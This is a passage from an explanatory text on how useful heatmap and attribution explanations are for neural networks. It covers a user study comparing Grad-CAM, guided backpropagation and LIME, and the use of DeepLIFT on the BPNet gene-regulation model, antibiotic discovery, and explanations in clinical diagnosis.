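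For each of 12 classes, participants saw three photographs with their heatmaps. They estimated what percentage of the class the network classified correctly, then predicted whether it had classified each of six further photographs correctly. The table gives the average results, along with three of the seven automatic scores.

| Measure | Grad-CAM | Guided backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
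| Trust in the heatmaps (1 to 5) | 3.35 | 3.34 | 3.41 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation (1 to 5) | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.87 |
| Error in the estimated accuracy, in points | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
| Wrong predictions about single photographs | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.901 | 0.850 | 0.874 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.127 | 0.069 | 0.128 |
| Share of the heatmap on the object (higher is better) | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.41 |

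Trust and satisfaction didn't differ significantly between the groups. People who saw Grad-CAM made the best estimates of accuracy and significantly better predictions about single photographs than the LIME group. But guided backpropagation did best on four of the seven automatic scores. Its heatmaps barely change when the network's weights are randomised, and none of the seven scores measures that.

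The automatic scores also predicted people's performance poorly within each group. For guided backpropagation and LIME, people made better estimates when deletion scores were better, as one would hope. But for Grad-CAM and LIME, people made better estimates when the heatmaps were less stable. With only 12 classes and 21 separate tests, some of these links may be due to chance.

The experiment had no group without heatmaps, so the results rank the methods without showing whether any of them helped. The participants' error rates aren't encouraging. ResNet-50 classifies about three quarters of ImageNet photographs correctly, so if the chosen photographs were typical, someone who always answered "correct" would have been wrong only about 25% of the time.

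*Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 97 papers with user studies, covering many kinds of explanation. Explanations generally made people feel that they understood a model better, but the results were mixed when researchers tested that understanding, for example by asking people to predict the model's output. Only about half of the studies on trust found that explanations increased it.

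### Learning about the world

Scientists sometimes train a network on data that nobody fully understands and then use explanations to find out what the network has learned. An attribution describes the network, so a claim about nature needs a separate test.

A study of gene regulation shows how this can work. Transcription factors are proteins that attach to DNA and help switch genes on or off. In 2021 Žiga Avsec and colleagues, including two of the inventors of DeepLIFT, published BPNet, a convolutional network that reads 1,000 bases of DNA and predicts, base by base, where four transcription factors attach in mouse stem cells. The researchers took several steps to get from the network to laboratory experiments.

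1. They used DeepLIFT to score how much each base contributed to the predicted binding.
2. They grouped similar high-scoring stretches, which gave them the short DNA patterns that each protein recognises.
3. They measured the distances between these patterns in the genome. Patterns for one of the proteins, Nanog, tended to lie about 10.5 bases apart or at multiples of that distance. The DNA helix makes one full turn in about 10.5 bases, so the proteins would sit on the same side of it.
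4. They placed pairs of patterns in artificial sequences and ran the network on them. It predicted that a pattern for another protein, Sox2, would strengthen Nanog's binding nearby, with much less effect in the other direction.
5. They used the gene-editing tool CRISPR to change these patterns in living cells, then measured the binding again. Destroying a Sox2 pattern also weakened Nanog's binding, as the network had predicted.

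The attributions supplied the patterns, but the prediction about Sox2 and Nanog came from running the network on new sequences. The gene edits confirmed the direction of the effect at selected sites, but they are weaker evidence of how common the effect is across the genome.

Explanations have also guided the search for antibiotics. In 2023 Felix Wong and colleagues measured how 39,312 compounds affected the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus*, trained networks on the results and scored about 12 million more compounds. For promising candidates, they looked for a part of the molecule that was enough to give a high predicted score. They then tested 283 compounds in the laboratory, and active compounds were more common in the chemical classes that the explanations identified. One class reduced infections with drug-resistant bacteria in mice.

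In other cases, explanations have shown that a network learned less chemistry than its accuracy suggested. *Chemical and biological language models in molecular design* describes networks that predict how strongly a drug-like molecule binds to a protein from their combined structure. The networks' accuracy led researchers to conclude that they had learned how the molecule and protein interact. Control calculations and explanations later showed that the predictions depended largely on similar molecules memorized from the training data. Similar molecules often bind with similar strength, so memorization alone can produce fairly accurate predictions.

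### Why the results differ so much between uses

The researchers who studied horses, chest X-rays and DNA treated an explanation as a guess and tested it by pasting in a tag, swapping a marker or editing a gene. The results of these tests didn't depend on whether the heatmap was faithful, so a wrong heatmap would have led to a failed experiment. A doctor with a patient waiting usually can't edit the scan and run the model again, so a wrong heatmap can lead directly to a wrong decision.

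The uses also differ in how often an explanation has to be informative. A developer can learn nothing from most of a thousand heatmaps and still find a serious fault in one group. A doctor needs the heatmap for a particular patient to help judge whether the prediction is right. Often the heatmap can't do this. For example, a bright area over the lower lung may fit both pneumonia and heart failure.

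Knowing the subject also helps. Anyone can see that a line of text is not part of a horse, but it takes more thought to see why a highlighted bone makes a diagnosis of pneumonia suspect. The clinicians in Jabbour's study could have made that connection, but they had only a few cases from which to work out what the model was doing. People who test a model before a hospital adopts it are better placed to do this, because they can compare many heatmaps, change the suspicious feature and measure how often the diagnosis changes.
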